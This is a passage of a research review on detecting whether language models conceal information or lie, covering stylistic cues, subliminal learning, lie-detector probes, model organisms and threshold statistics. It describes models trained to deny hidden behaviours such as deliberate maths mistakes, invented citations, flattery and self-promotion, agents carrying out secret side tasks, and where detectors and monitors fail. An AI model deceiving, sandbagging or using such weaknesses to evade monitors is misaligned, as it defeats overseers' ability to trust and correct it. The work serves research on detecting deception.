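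Reversing the guesses would give an accuracy of 75% for Opus and 91% for GPT-5.4. Psychologists also use scores below chance to detect people who fake memory problems. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers to a forced-choice test will score at about chance, so a person who scores significantly lower must know the answers and be avoiding them.

The cue is useful only if the reader knows whether the model is avoiding the subject. Suppose Opus writes half its stories under the ordinary instruction and half under the stronger one, and a guesser always picks the story closer to the word. The guesser will be right 78% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second, or about 52% overall, even though both sets of stories contain the information.

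A tester could find the right direction from stories with known secrets, but only if the same model wrote them under the same conditions. Even moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message raised the result for GPT-5.4 from 42%, below chance, to 56%, slightly above it. Someone investigating a suspicious story usually can't see the hidden instructions, so they don't know which conditions to reproduce.

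Telling guessers to look for topics that a story seemed to avoid raised accuracy above chance for Opus and Grok, but the other four models tested this way remained below chance or close to it. These guessers also knew that the writer had been told to avoid its word, which a real reader would have to work out.

Avoidance is even harder to interpret without a candidate word. A violent story, for example, is far from "patience" but also from many other ideas. Under the stronger instruction, guessers named the secret in 2 of 210 attempts.

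When told to avoid its secret, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even for secrets such as "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. The hospital story reveals nothing on its own, but someone with all 15 stories might notice that it is the exception.

### Answer length, punctuation and layout

No published study seems to have compared lists and headings in honest and concealing answers from the same model. The closest evidence concerns length and punctuation. Layout might seem harder for a model to control than theme, because a writer trying to hide a subject has no obvious reason to think about bullet points.

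*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a detective game played at an Italian science festival. Players questioned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one instructed to tell the truth and the other allowed to lie, about an incident such as an offensive email. They correctly identified the deceptive copy in 56.6% of 415 games.

The two roles produced noticeably different text:

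| Feature of each answer | Truthful role | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Answers with a hedge, such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |

A simple classifier that compared the two copies on these features and on ellipses identified the deceptive one in 75.6% of games. Choosing the copy that used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time. Both methods had an honest copy to compare with the suspect, usually over several answers. A tester who had only one answer and treated any hedge as a sign of deception would have a balanced accuracy of (0.298 + 0.834)/2, or about 0.57.

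Even these differences may come from the instructions. In the deceptive role, the model had to divert the conversation if the player asked about the crime, and asking the detective a question is one way to do that. In the truthful role, it had to explain anything it left out, which takes extra words. All the games used the same three scenarios, so the classifier may have learned how these roles sound rather than how a lie differs from the truth. Candussio and colleagues also labelled answers by role, even though the deceptive copy could choose to tell the truth. Both copies had to answer in one concise paragraph, which left no room for headings or lists.

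*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found that models developed in China gave shorter answers to 145 political questions, refused more often and made more errors than models developed elsewhere. The differences shrank for less sensitive questions, so they don't just reflect a general preference for short answers. However, the study compared different models, and a short answer could result from either withheld knowledge or a gap in the training data.

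The positions of the answers a model chooses can also reveal that it was told to do badly. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a small Llama model spread its answers almost evenly over the positions in a multiple-choice test when it was honest, but chose certain positions far more often when told to underperform. According to the study, this may partly reflect how the options were arranged, and a more capable model could imitate an honest distribution.

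### Differences that have nothing to do with hiding

An answer's formatting depends heavily on which model wrote it. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced everything in models' responses except marks for features such as bold text, headings and lists. A classifier could still identify the source model with up to 77.7% accuracy. If a tester took the honest answers from one model and the concealing ones from another, the same classifier could appear to detect lies.

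Topic also affects style. *Beyond Belief* (2026) had four models write false news items and checked whether each item addressed the reader as "you". Nearly a fifth of the finance items did, compared with none of those on education or elections. Since all the items were false, a tester who compared false finance items with true election items would find a difference in style that had nothing to do with truth.

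Ready-made sets of true and false answers can have similar problems. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six features of answers, including length, hedging and use of negatives. Without seeing the questions, it separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 0.973 on HaluEval QA.

The main clue in HaluEval was length, since the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. In TruthfulQA it was negation, because the correct reply to a misconception is often that something doesn't happen. No model was hiding anything when it gave these answers, so someone who used them as examples of lies and honest statements would mistake an effect of how the datasets were made for a sign of deception.

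### A test for formatting

A fair test would use one model, with the same settings, and keep the user's request the same word for word. Suppose the request is "What risks does our company face next year?" and the hidden fact is that the company is short of capital. The tester could use three versions of the system prompt:

| Version | Does the prompt mention the shortage? | What must the model leave out? |
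|---|---|---|
| Concealing | Yes | The shortage |
| Open | Yes | An irrelevant fact about an office move |
| Uninformed | No | The same fact about the office move |

All three prompts should mention the office move and contain the same number of facts, so that their length and complexity are as similar as possible. Each prompt also forbids one subject, so none has more rules than the others.

The uninformed version is needed because omitting a fact can change the layout by itself. If the open answer lists six risks and the concealing answer lists five, the missing bullet point may only reflect the omitted fact. A model that was never told about the shortage would also list five. Only a difference between the concealing and uninformed answers would suggest that formatting reveals concealment.

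The tester should use many requests on different topics and let the model choose the format. The interface may remove headings or turn symbols into bullet points, so the tester needs to save the raw text. Longer answers usually have more headings and list items, so counting these per 100 words and comparing answers of similar length helps separate layout from length. The tester should report length as a separate cue.

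After choosing the features in a pilot, the tester should measure their AUROC on new requests, then repeat the comparison with another hidden fact in place of the shortage. If the concealing answers have fewer headings only when the subject is money, the cue depends on the subject. The experiment would test only instructed concealment, but it needs few resources and would show whether the idea deserves further work.

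### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A large collection of a model's outputs can contain information about the model even when their theme and layout look innocent. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that looks unrelated to the trait. In the usual experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything else and train a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining examples.

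The student never sees the prompt about cats, but in some experiments it becomes much more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way, according to Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) treats this shared origin as a condition of the original finding, but Hu and colleagues cite later work in which a wider range of questions allowed transfer between different models.

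The student's learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to a model's weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. In one case, the student said "wolf" in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it said "wolf" in 50.4% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

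*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that training all the weights usually prevented transfer, but penalties limiting how far the model changed could restore it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without low-rank adaptation when researchers alter the teacher's internal activations instead of its prompt. How researchers give the teacher its trait may therefore matter as much as how they train the student.

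The data can contain the trait even when the student doesn't acquire it. Hu and colleagues used the model's weights to search for a system prompt that would make 10,000 of the teacher's number sequences as probable as possible. In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting prompt named the right animal. The method also worked on data that had hardly changed the student's preferences.

Much of this information is in how often certain numbers appear. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws matching the frequencies of the first numbers in its answers. Small models trained on these artificial sequences showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer, so the trait didn't depend on a message hidden in any particular sequence.

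More examples usually make the effect stronger. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, in one experiment with models that read both text and images, the effect grew from 3.2 percentage points with 512 examples to 9.9 with 8,000, though more data did not help in every setting. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a trait by adding a known vector (a list of numbers) to its internal activations, then tried to recover that vector from the teacher's outputs.

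A few hundred examples were enough to recover the vector almost exactly when they included the teacher's full probability distribution at each token. Recovery from the chosen tokens alone remained much worse even after tens of thousands of examples, because each token is one random draw and so gives only noisy information about the distribution. The original prediction about leakage was partly right, because token probabilities can contain information that is hard to recover from text. But the experiment required the model's weights and many outputs with the same trait.

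Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that ordinary chat answers can also pass hidden quirks trained into a teacher model on to a student, though the effect was much smaller when the two had different base models.

None of this lets a tester reliably detect a prompt's influence in a single answer. Suppose a prompt about cats raises the share of numbers beginning with 7 from 10% to 12% (invented figures). If one answer contains ten numbers, counting those that begin with 7 gives an AUROC of only about 0.56. Across 10,000 such answers, the expected increase is 2,000 numbers, or about 20 standard deviations. Even then, the tester would have to know which numbers to count and how often the model normally produces them.

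## Testing a cue on models trained to conceal

As the experiments on token probabilities showed, a cue found in models instructed to lie may indicate only that the instruction is present. Such a cue would fail on a model trained to conceal something, because its prompt contains no instruction to lie.

Honest answers given under an instruction to lie would help to tell the difference, but models disobey too rarely to supply many. A tester can instead remove the instruction and use a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. It is then harder to tell whether a false answer is a lie, because the model may have learned to believe it. When a model follows an instruction to give the wrong answer, the tester has at least some reason to think it knew the right one.

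### Showing what a model believes

A model that is keeping up a lie will repeat it when asked what it believes, so the tester has to ask in another setting, where the model has no reason to deceive, and assume that it holds the same belief in both. Smith and colleagues think this assumption is often unsafe, because a model's beliefs change with context far more than a person's do. The tester can't avoid the assumption by establishing the belief within the suspicious conversation, because a way to do that would already be a lie detector.

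People who study deception in animals can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody is sure what drives, if any, to attribute to a language model. In an ordinary conversation, the model also produces only words, so it takes no actions that might contradict them. If two of its statements conflict, the tester has to decide which one to treat as the belief.

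Scenarios that pressure a model to lie don't settle whether a cue reveals concealment. In one item from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well and described its own rigid posture and racing adrenaline, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. This supports their objection that a model playing a liar may only be writing fiction.

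Another test comes from an early version of a dataset that its makers have since revised. A user asked a question about viruses, said that the right answer would help to build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter as the reply. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter and then explained that its reply was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. A scorer who checked only the letter would have recorded a lie, although the model had told the user what it was doing.

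The chain of thought can provide better labels. If a model writes that it knows a fact and intends to deny it, few people would dispute that the denial is a lie. But labels taken from the reasoning favour detectors that read the reasoning. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and admits 60 of them in its reasoning. If the tester keeps only those 60 and a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 57, the monitor appears to catch 95% of lies, even if it would miss the other 40. If the tester instead labels the other 40 honest, a detector that correctly flags them will appear to raise false alarms.

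Smith and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards lying, and only one can use the lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 780 games. The detector could also raise the win rate by picking up something specific to the game, such as a player's role, so the tester would need to vary the rules.

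### Thirteen models with a known secret

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held beliefs opposite to their outputs. For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The best evidence came from earlier models with the same secret as the bakery model, but even there the belief was inconsistent. One model that was supposed to treat the user as female assumed a male user in 23% of new tasks.

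They therefore trained their own organisms from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. There were seven hidden behaviours:

- treating the user as female, or as male (two separate organisms);
- making deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English;
- inventing citations in answers about AI safety;
- giving uncritical praise to users who seemed to be researchers at Anthropic;
- promoting itself over rival models;
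- dodging requests that might increase animal suffering.

Each organism also denied its behaviour when asked about it. One of the 14 combinations didn't lie consistently enough to use, which left 13.

To build an organism, Cooney and colleagues first wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and the denial. Another model wrote about 2,000 questions, some to bring out the behaviour and others to show where it should stop. The Qwen model answered them with the system prompt in place, and a third model made small corrections. The researchers then deleted the system prompt and trained the Qwen model on the remaining text, including its reasoning, until it behaved the same way without the prompt.

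To check that the organisms held the hidden beliefs, they first discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. This isn't conclusive, because the organisms had been trained on reasoning that stated the belief and might have learned to write such sentences without using them. So they also gave some of the organisms new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it, such as translations like the bakery one. The gender organisms acted on the intended belief in 60% of these tasks for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms got new maths problems, some disguised as interview puzzles, and reasoned about underperforming on 94% of them.

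A score below 100% is not a major concern, because a model can often give a reasonable answer without using the user's gender. A bigger limitation is that this second test covered only the gender and maths organisms, so the evidence of belief for the other seven comes from the reasoning alone.

The lies came from direct questions about the secret, with 78 questions for the gender organisms, 50 for the maths organisms and 40 for each of the other behaviours. Control questions had the same form but concerned something the organism had no reason to hide. For example, a gender organism was also asked whether it knew the user's age or hair colour, and its honest answer was no. A detector that only reacts to "I don't know that about you" would flag this honest answer as well as the lie.

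### How far the scores fell

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues assembled a set of instructed lies called Varied Deception. It uses trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, 64 system prompts that encourage honesty, and 64 that encourage lying through direct orders, role-play or pressure. They ran it on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

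They tested four detectors. One was the classifier that uses the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" after unrelated questions, now with 50 questions. Two were probes on the model's activations. The Apollo probe, named after the organisation behind the original method, averages its score over the answer's tokens. The did-you-lie probe uses the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" when the model is asked whether it lied in its last message. The fourth was a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole conversation and the reasoning but not the system prompt.

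All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. On its own, this result would be encouraging for detecting lies in future systems. The table shows the medians for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
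| Log-probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

For the log-probability classifier, the fall in AUROC corresponds to a drop in *d* from about 2.1 to 0.4. The starting figure may be somewhat high, because the classifier's balanced accuracy was only 0.76 and 0.80 on the two Qwen models from which the organisms came. Measured from those scores, balanced accuracy falls by about 0.28 rather than 0.35, but it still ends at chance.

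The two measures also suggest different amounts of remaining signal, because balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off. Cooney and colleagues set it so that each of these detectors flagged 1% of answers to a general set of instructions. If the same cut-off also flagged 1% of the honest control answers, a cue with a *d* of 0.4 would catch only about 3% of the lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.51. The best possible cut-off would raise that to about 0.59. For the Apollo probe, whose AUROC corresponds to a *d* of 0.95, a better cut-off could have given about 0.68 instead of 0.52. So the two probes ranked the answers about equally well, and most of the difference in their balanced accuracy comes from their cut-offs.

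Small choices in setting a cut-off can greatly change the main result. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the original Apollo experiment, they found that its code did not calculate the cut-off as the paper described. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught on one test from 96% to 73.2%.

The judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. It had an unfair advantage, because the organisms had learned to state their secret in the reasoning and Cooney and colleagues had removed the cases where they didn't. The judge also relied heavily on the reasoning to detect instructed lies. It scored 0.95 and 0.97 on the two Qwen models. On four older models that answer without separate reasoning (three from Google's Gemma family and Meta's Llama 3.3), even this very capable judge could barely detect the lies from the conversation alone, scoring only 0.52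 to 0.60.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector could support a claim such as "this model doesn't believe it has a hidden goal" with 95% confidence. They think a detector might still be useful alongside other tools in an audit, because investigators can use a moderate signal to decide where to look.

### The same secret as an instruction

The drop from instructed lies to trained ones suggests that training hid the cue. But the models also lied about different things in the two tests. In the instructed test they gave wrong answers to trivia questions, while the trained organisms denied facts about themselves or the user. To separate the two explanations, Cooney and colleagues gave the system prompt for the gender secret to a Qwen 3.5 27B that had not been trained to conceal it.

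The log-probability classifier did poorly here too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.51 and an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.70. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 and 0.68. Training therefore can't be the only cause of their failure, because both detectors performed poorly on this kind of denial before any training. The did-you-lie probe, by contrast, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on trained organisms probably comes from the training.

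The log-probability classifier may have failed on the prompted secret for another reason. In Varied Deception, lies and honest answers come from different system prompts. With the gender secret, the same prompt appears to have produced both the false denials and the honest control answers. If the classifier mainly responds to an instruction to lie, that instruction would be present for every answer, and the AUROC would fall towards 0.5. This fits the earlier finding that the classifier raised false alarms when a conversation contained an instruction to lie but no lie. Cooney and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and it's also possible that denying knowledge of someone's gender affects later answers less than giving a wrong answer does.

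The follow-up used one model and one secret, so it doesn't show whether the maths or citation organisms would follow the same pattern. With 78 lies and 80 honest answers, its AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04. The classifier probably did better than chance, but there are too few answers to tell whether it did better on the prompted secret than on the trained one.

### Kinds of lie a detector hasn't seen

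A detector also has to work on kinds of lies that its developer didn't think of. Liars' Bench, a dataset that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, can be used to test this. It contains lies and honest answers from open-weight models, and varies both what the models lie about and why. Some lie because a prompt tells them to, some because the user says the truth would help cause harm, and some because of their training. According to Cooney and colleagues, activation probes and the log-probability classifier both had balanced accuracy near chance in many of these settings.

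In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used part of this dataset to measure what an auditor gains from more access to a model. They trained small neural networks to recognise lies by four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The first networks received only the question and the reply. The next also received eight numbers summarising the reply's log-probabilities, and the rest received activations from progressively more layers.

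The training lies were simple. A system prompt asked the model for either truth or deception, and the model then had to say whether a statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" was true. With 3,000 examples and the largest network, the average AUROC on new statements was 0.86 from the text alone, 0.90 with log-probabilities and 0.98 with one layer of activations. Log-probabilities raised the text-only AUROC by less than 0.01 for Gemma and by 0.085 for Mistral. The text alone therefore accounted for much of the 0.90. One lie about Bishkek, for example, included the invented detail that it is a traditional dish.

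The networks did not receive the system prompt as input, but Goyal and colleagues obtained the log-probabilities and activations by feeding each reply back through the model with that prompt still in place. Both could therefore contain traces of the instruction to deceive, and Goyal and colleagues suspect that the networks partly learned to recognise that instruction.

With full access, the same networks' average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were absent from the training data. The hardest case was a multiple-choice question from a user who stated a harmful purpose. The model had to reply with one letter, and the dataset counts the reply as a lie if it differs from the model's answer under neutral conditions.

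| Model | Text only | With log-probabilities | With activations as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Here the log-probabilities carried over better than the activations, the best result for a secondary channel in this comparison. More training examples slightly improved the networks' performance on new kinds of lie when they had only text and log-probabilities, but slightly worsened it when they had activations. The log-probabilities are summarized in eight numbers, which gives a network less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

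But when the reply is a single letter, the eight figures reflect little more than how sure the model was of that letter and of stopping there. A model that is unsure between two options tends to give its choice a low probability and is also more likely to change its choice from one prompt to the next. The dataset would label some of those changes as lies. Its makers tried to prevent this by first establishing the model's answer with several neutral prompts, but the labels still look doubtful. When Cooney and colleagues had another model review these questions for Llama, it disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest.

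In another of the new tests, the user again stated a harmful purpose but asked only whether the model knew the answer to a question. A denial counted as a lie if the model did know the answer. For Qwen, the detector's AUROC with full access was 0.87, but it fell to 0.62 when Goyal and colleagues compared false denials only with honest ones. Most of the original success came from telling "I don't know" apart from "yes", which doesn't require detecting whether the model is lying.

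Training a lie detector on a wide range of lies may do little to help it detect other kinds. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings, including factual lies, hidden abilities, flattery and false explanations of a model's own reasoning. They trained Gemma 3 models to judge their own transcripts by answering A for a lie or B for the truth, and scored how strongly the model favoured A. The detector is therefore also a secondary channel, because its score depends on the probability of a token. After training on half of the kinds of lie, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those kinds but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without any training.

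Whether a detector worked in a new setting depended on how similar that setting looked to the one it was trained on. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Combining several datasets made no difference, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, which suggests that the models were learning to recognise the settings.

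Labelling was again a problem. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled answers by whether they changed under pressure, then had GPT-5 review the labels using all the available evidence, which changed about a quarter of them. Some answers had probably changed by chance, and in other cases the model may have had no information about what caused its answer. In one setting, a star marked an incorrect option, and models often chose that option and gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. If the part of the process that wrote the explanation had no information about the star's influence, asking the model whether it lied could not reveal that influence.

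None of the new lies in these two studies came from models trained to conceal. The studies show that a detector can fail on new lies even when a prompt still produces them, so success on a model trained to keep one secret would be weak evidence of success on another. EleutherAI, a research group that ran a contest for lie detectors, adds that both the prompted and trained lies in its contest often concerned facts that someone could check without understanding the model's goals. A false account of why a model recommended one plan over another would be a harder test.

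### A test for trained concealment

Someone who has found a cue in instructed lies could test it on models trained to conceal as follows, while still fixing the cue in advance and using new questions.

1. Choose a secret that should affect tasks in which nobody asks about it, and check that it does before scoring any detector. The new tasks should look unlike the training examples. Training one organism with the opposite secret helps, because a model that used feminine endings for everyone would pass the female test without believing anything about the user. The check mustn't supply the belief either. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" may be harmless, but starting it with part of the answer is not.

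2. Build two versions from the same base model, one trained and one with the secret in its system prompt, and ask both the same questions. In the prompted version, the lies and the honest answers should come from the same system prompt. Otherwise the test will again reward a cue to the instruction.

3. Include honest answers of two kinds. The organism should answer control questions about things it isn't hiding, and the untrained model should answer the questions about the secret, where its "I don't know" is true. Each comparison has a weakness. The first changes the topic and the second changes the model, but together they allow a correction:

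 extra = (organism on secret − organism on controls) − (untrained on secret − untrained on controls)

Suppose the cue averages 0.62 and 0.50 for the organism and 0.58 and 0.49 for the untrained model (invented numbers). The difference is 0.12 for the organism and 0.09 for the untrained model. Since the untrained model isn't concealing anything, only the extra 0.03 in the organism could be due to concealment.

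4. Hold out whole kinds of lie. If a tester has organisms with seven secrets, the weights and the cut-off should come from some of them and the final score from the rest, with each secret taking a turn among the rest. If the AUROC varies between secrets with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average over seven has a standard error of about 0.04, and only more secrets would reduce it.

5. Report the AUROC alongside the balanced accuracy at a cut-off chosen beforehand, and compare both with a detector that sees only the text. Where the reasoning is readable, a judge should read it too, but the tester should say how many cases were removed because the reasoning didn't mention the secret.

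The comparison with the untrained model matters most for methods that ask a model about itself. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many earlier model organisms, confessed to four of the hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of questions about them, although nobody had trained it to have them. The two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of questions. With Llama, a tester could mistake an ordinary tendency to say yes for a real confession.

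Comparing the prompted and trained versions helps to locate a failure:

| Prompted version | Trained version | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cue works | Cue works | The cue doesn't depend on having the secret in the prompt |
| Cue works | Cue fails | Training changed or removed the cue |
| Cue fails | Cue fails | The cue doesn't apply to this kind of lie |
| Cue fails | Cue works | The cue may be a side effect of the training |

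The did-you-lie probe fits the second row, at least in part, and the log-probability classifier fits the third. A result in the first row would be much stronger evidence than any secondary channel has produced so far, but it wouldn't cover a model whose concealment arose in some other way. Cooney and colleagues made their organisms by copying a prompted model's behaviour, so the organisms may resemble prompted liars more than a model that learned to deceive on its own would. They also didn't train any organism to evade the detectors. A tester could give a separate team access to the cue, ask it to do that training, and require it to show, by the same checks as before, that the model still holds the belief.

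## Deciding whether one answer conceals something

Even when a cue has held up on new questions and new kinds of lie, a tester with a single suspicious answer needs to know how likely that answer is to conceal something. This depends on the cue, the threshold, and how common concealment is among the answers the tester checks.

### Setting the threshold

The tester first scores a large set of honest answers from the same model, on the same kind of task as the suspicious answer, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, say 1%, score above it. That share is the false positive rate. This step doesn't require answers that conceal something, which helps because realistic examples are scarce. The tester uses those afterwards to estimate how many the threshold catches.

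A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate depends on the few highest-scoring honest answers. With 300 honest answers, only three lie at or above it, and the true false positive rate could easily be from 0.2% to 2.4%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

Some detectors can't reach a 1% false-positive rate. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), commercial models read records of AI agents at work and rated each step's suspiciousness from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, or its provider blocked the request, on about 5% of the honest steps. If refusals and blocks count as the highest suspicion score, no usable threshold can flag fewer than about 5% of honest steps.

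### From a threshold to a verdict

Take 10,000 answers, of which 100 conceal something, so the base rate is 1%. A threshold that flags 1% of the 9,900 honest answers gives 99 false alarms, however good the cue is. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the honest mean, and

share of concealing answers caught = Φ(d − 2.33)

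With a *d* of 1.0, this is Φ(−1.33), or 0.09. The tester catches about 9 of the 100 concealing answers and raises 108 flags in all, so about 9% of the flags are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other cues. Its last column keeps the same cues and thresholds but uses 5,000 concealing and 5,000 honest answers.

| d | Caught, out of 100 | All flags | Flags that are correct, base rate 1% | Flags that are correct, base rate 50% |
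|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 100 | 1% | 57% |
| 0.55 | 4 | 103 | 4% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 9 | 108 | 9% | 90% |
| 2.1 | 41 | 140 | 29% | 98% |

The last column shows why laboratory figures look so much better. With equal numbers of lies and honest answers, as in most experiments, there are fewer honest answers to cause false alarms and far more lies to find. The effect of the base rate is easiest to see in odds:

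odds after a flag = odds before × (share of concealing answers flagged ÷ share of honest answers flagged)

A *d* of 2.1 gives a likelihood ratio of 41. At a base rate of 1%, this raises the odds from 1:99 to 41:99, a probability of 29%. At a base rate of 50%, it raises them from 1:1 to 41:1, a probability of 98%.

Nobody knows how often answers conceal something in ordinary use, and the rate must differ between models and tasks. Anyone reporting a flag should therefore give the probability that it is correct at several plausible rates. If one answer in 1,000 conceals something, even the cue with a *d* of 2.1 is right about only 4% of the answers it flags.

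A stricter threshold makes each flag more reliable. If the tester flags only 0.1% of honest answers, the cue with a *d* of 2.1 gives about 10 false alarms and 16 correct flags, so 62% of its flags are correct. But it misses 84 of the 100 concealing answers instead of 59.

### Repeating the question

A tester who can ask the same question again can average the cue over several answers. This removes the random variation between runs, but not anything peculiar to the question, such as its difficulty. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of two answers to the same question, the average of *n* answers has an effect size of

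d / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose a single answer gives a *d* of 1.0, and the tester asks the same question ten times and averages the results. If the repeats were independent (ρ = 0), *d* would rise to 3.16, and a new 1% threshold, set on averages of ten honest answers, would catch 80 of the 100 cases instead of 9. With a ρ of 0.3, *d* rises only to 1.64 and the threshold catches 25, and unlimited repeats would catch no more than 31.

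Repetition also works well only if the model conceals consistently. If it did so in only half of its runs, the independent repeats would catch about 25 cases instead of 80. Repetition tests whether the model tends to conceal something in this situation, which is slightly different from whether this one answer conceals something. Someone who received one answer from a commercial chatbot may not be able to recreate the situation, because they can't see the operator's instructions.

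### Combining channels

Two channels can also support each other. If both have the same *d* and correlate at ρ among answers of the same kind, their sum has an effect size of

d × √(2/(1 + ρ))

If two cues each have a *d* of 1.0 and are uncorrelated, their sum has a *d* of 1.41 and catches 18 of the 100 cases at the 1% threshold. It catches 12 if their correlation is 0.5 and only 10 if it is 0.8, which is hardly better than one cue alone. When two cues are highly correlated, an honest answer that scores high on one by chance usually scores high on the other too, so the second adds little information. Response time and reasoning length are close to this extreme on an otherwise idle machine.

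One useful exception is a measure that can't detect concealment by itself but correlates with one that can. Suppose reasoning length has a *d* of 1.0, and a rating of the question's difficulty has a *d* of zero but correlates with length at 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the difficulty score from the length score removes variation unrelated to concealment. The difference between the groups stays at 1.0 while the standard deviation falls to 0.8, so *d* rises to 1.25.

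Testers should set one threshold on the cues' combined score, because false alarms from separate thresholds add up. If five independent cues each flag 1% of honest answers, together they flag 4.9%.

### What a cue adds to other methods

A cue from a secondary channel is worth using only if it adds to what the tester can learn by reading the answer, asking the model directly, reading the chain of thought or probing the activations. Suppose a judge who reads the answer has a *d* of 1.5 and reasoning length has a *d* of 0.55. If the two are uncorrelated, the best combination has a *d* of 1.60 and catches 23 of the 100 cases instead of 20. If they correlate at 0.37 (0.55/1.5), the best combination gives reasoning length no weight, even though it beats chance on its own.

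A tester can measure how much the cue adds by training the same kind of classifier with and without it and comparing the results on new questions. Goyal and colleagues did this for log-probabilities, which added almost nothing to the text for one model and a useful amount for another. The comparison should use the false positive rate the tester intends to work with, because classifiers with similar AUROCs can have very different detection rates at a strict threshold.

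In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 152,980 transcripts, half of which contained a false statement. In most of those, the conversation itself made clear that the statement was false, so the same labels could be used for every model. They then gave AI agents ordinary tasks. In half the runs of one test, they also told the agent to carry out a secret side task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "No" and "Yes".

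The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions. But on the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 73% of the steps from the start of the side task onwards. Depending on the test, this kind of probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model used as the reader.

The readers didn't see the agents' reasoning, so these results don't show that probes add anything to a chain of thought that someone can read. The agents' prompts also contained the instruction for the side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly dealt with this by counting steps before the side task began as honest, since the instruction was already in the prompt by then. They set each threshold on the same honest steps they used for scoring, so the false positive rate could be higher on new tasks.

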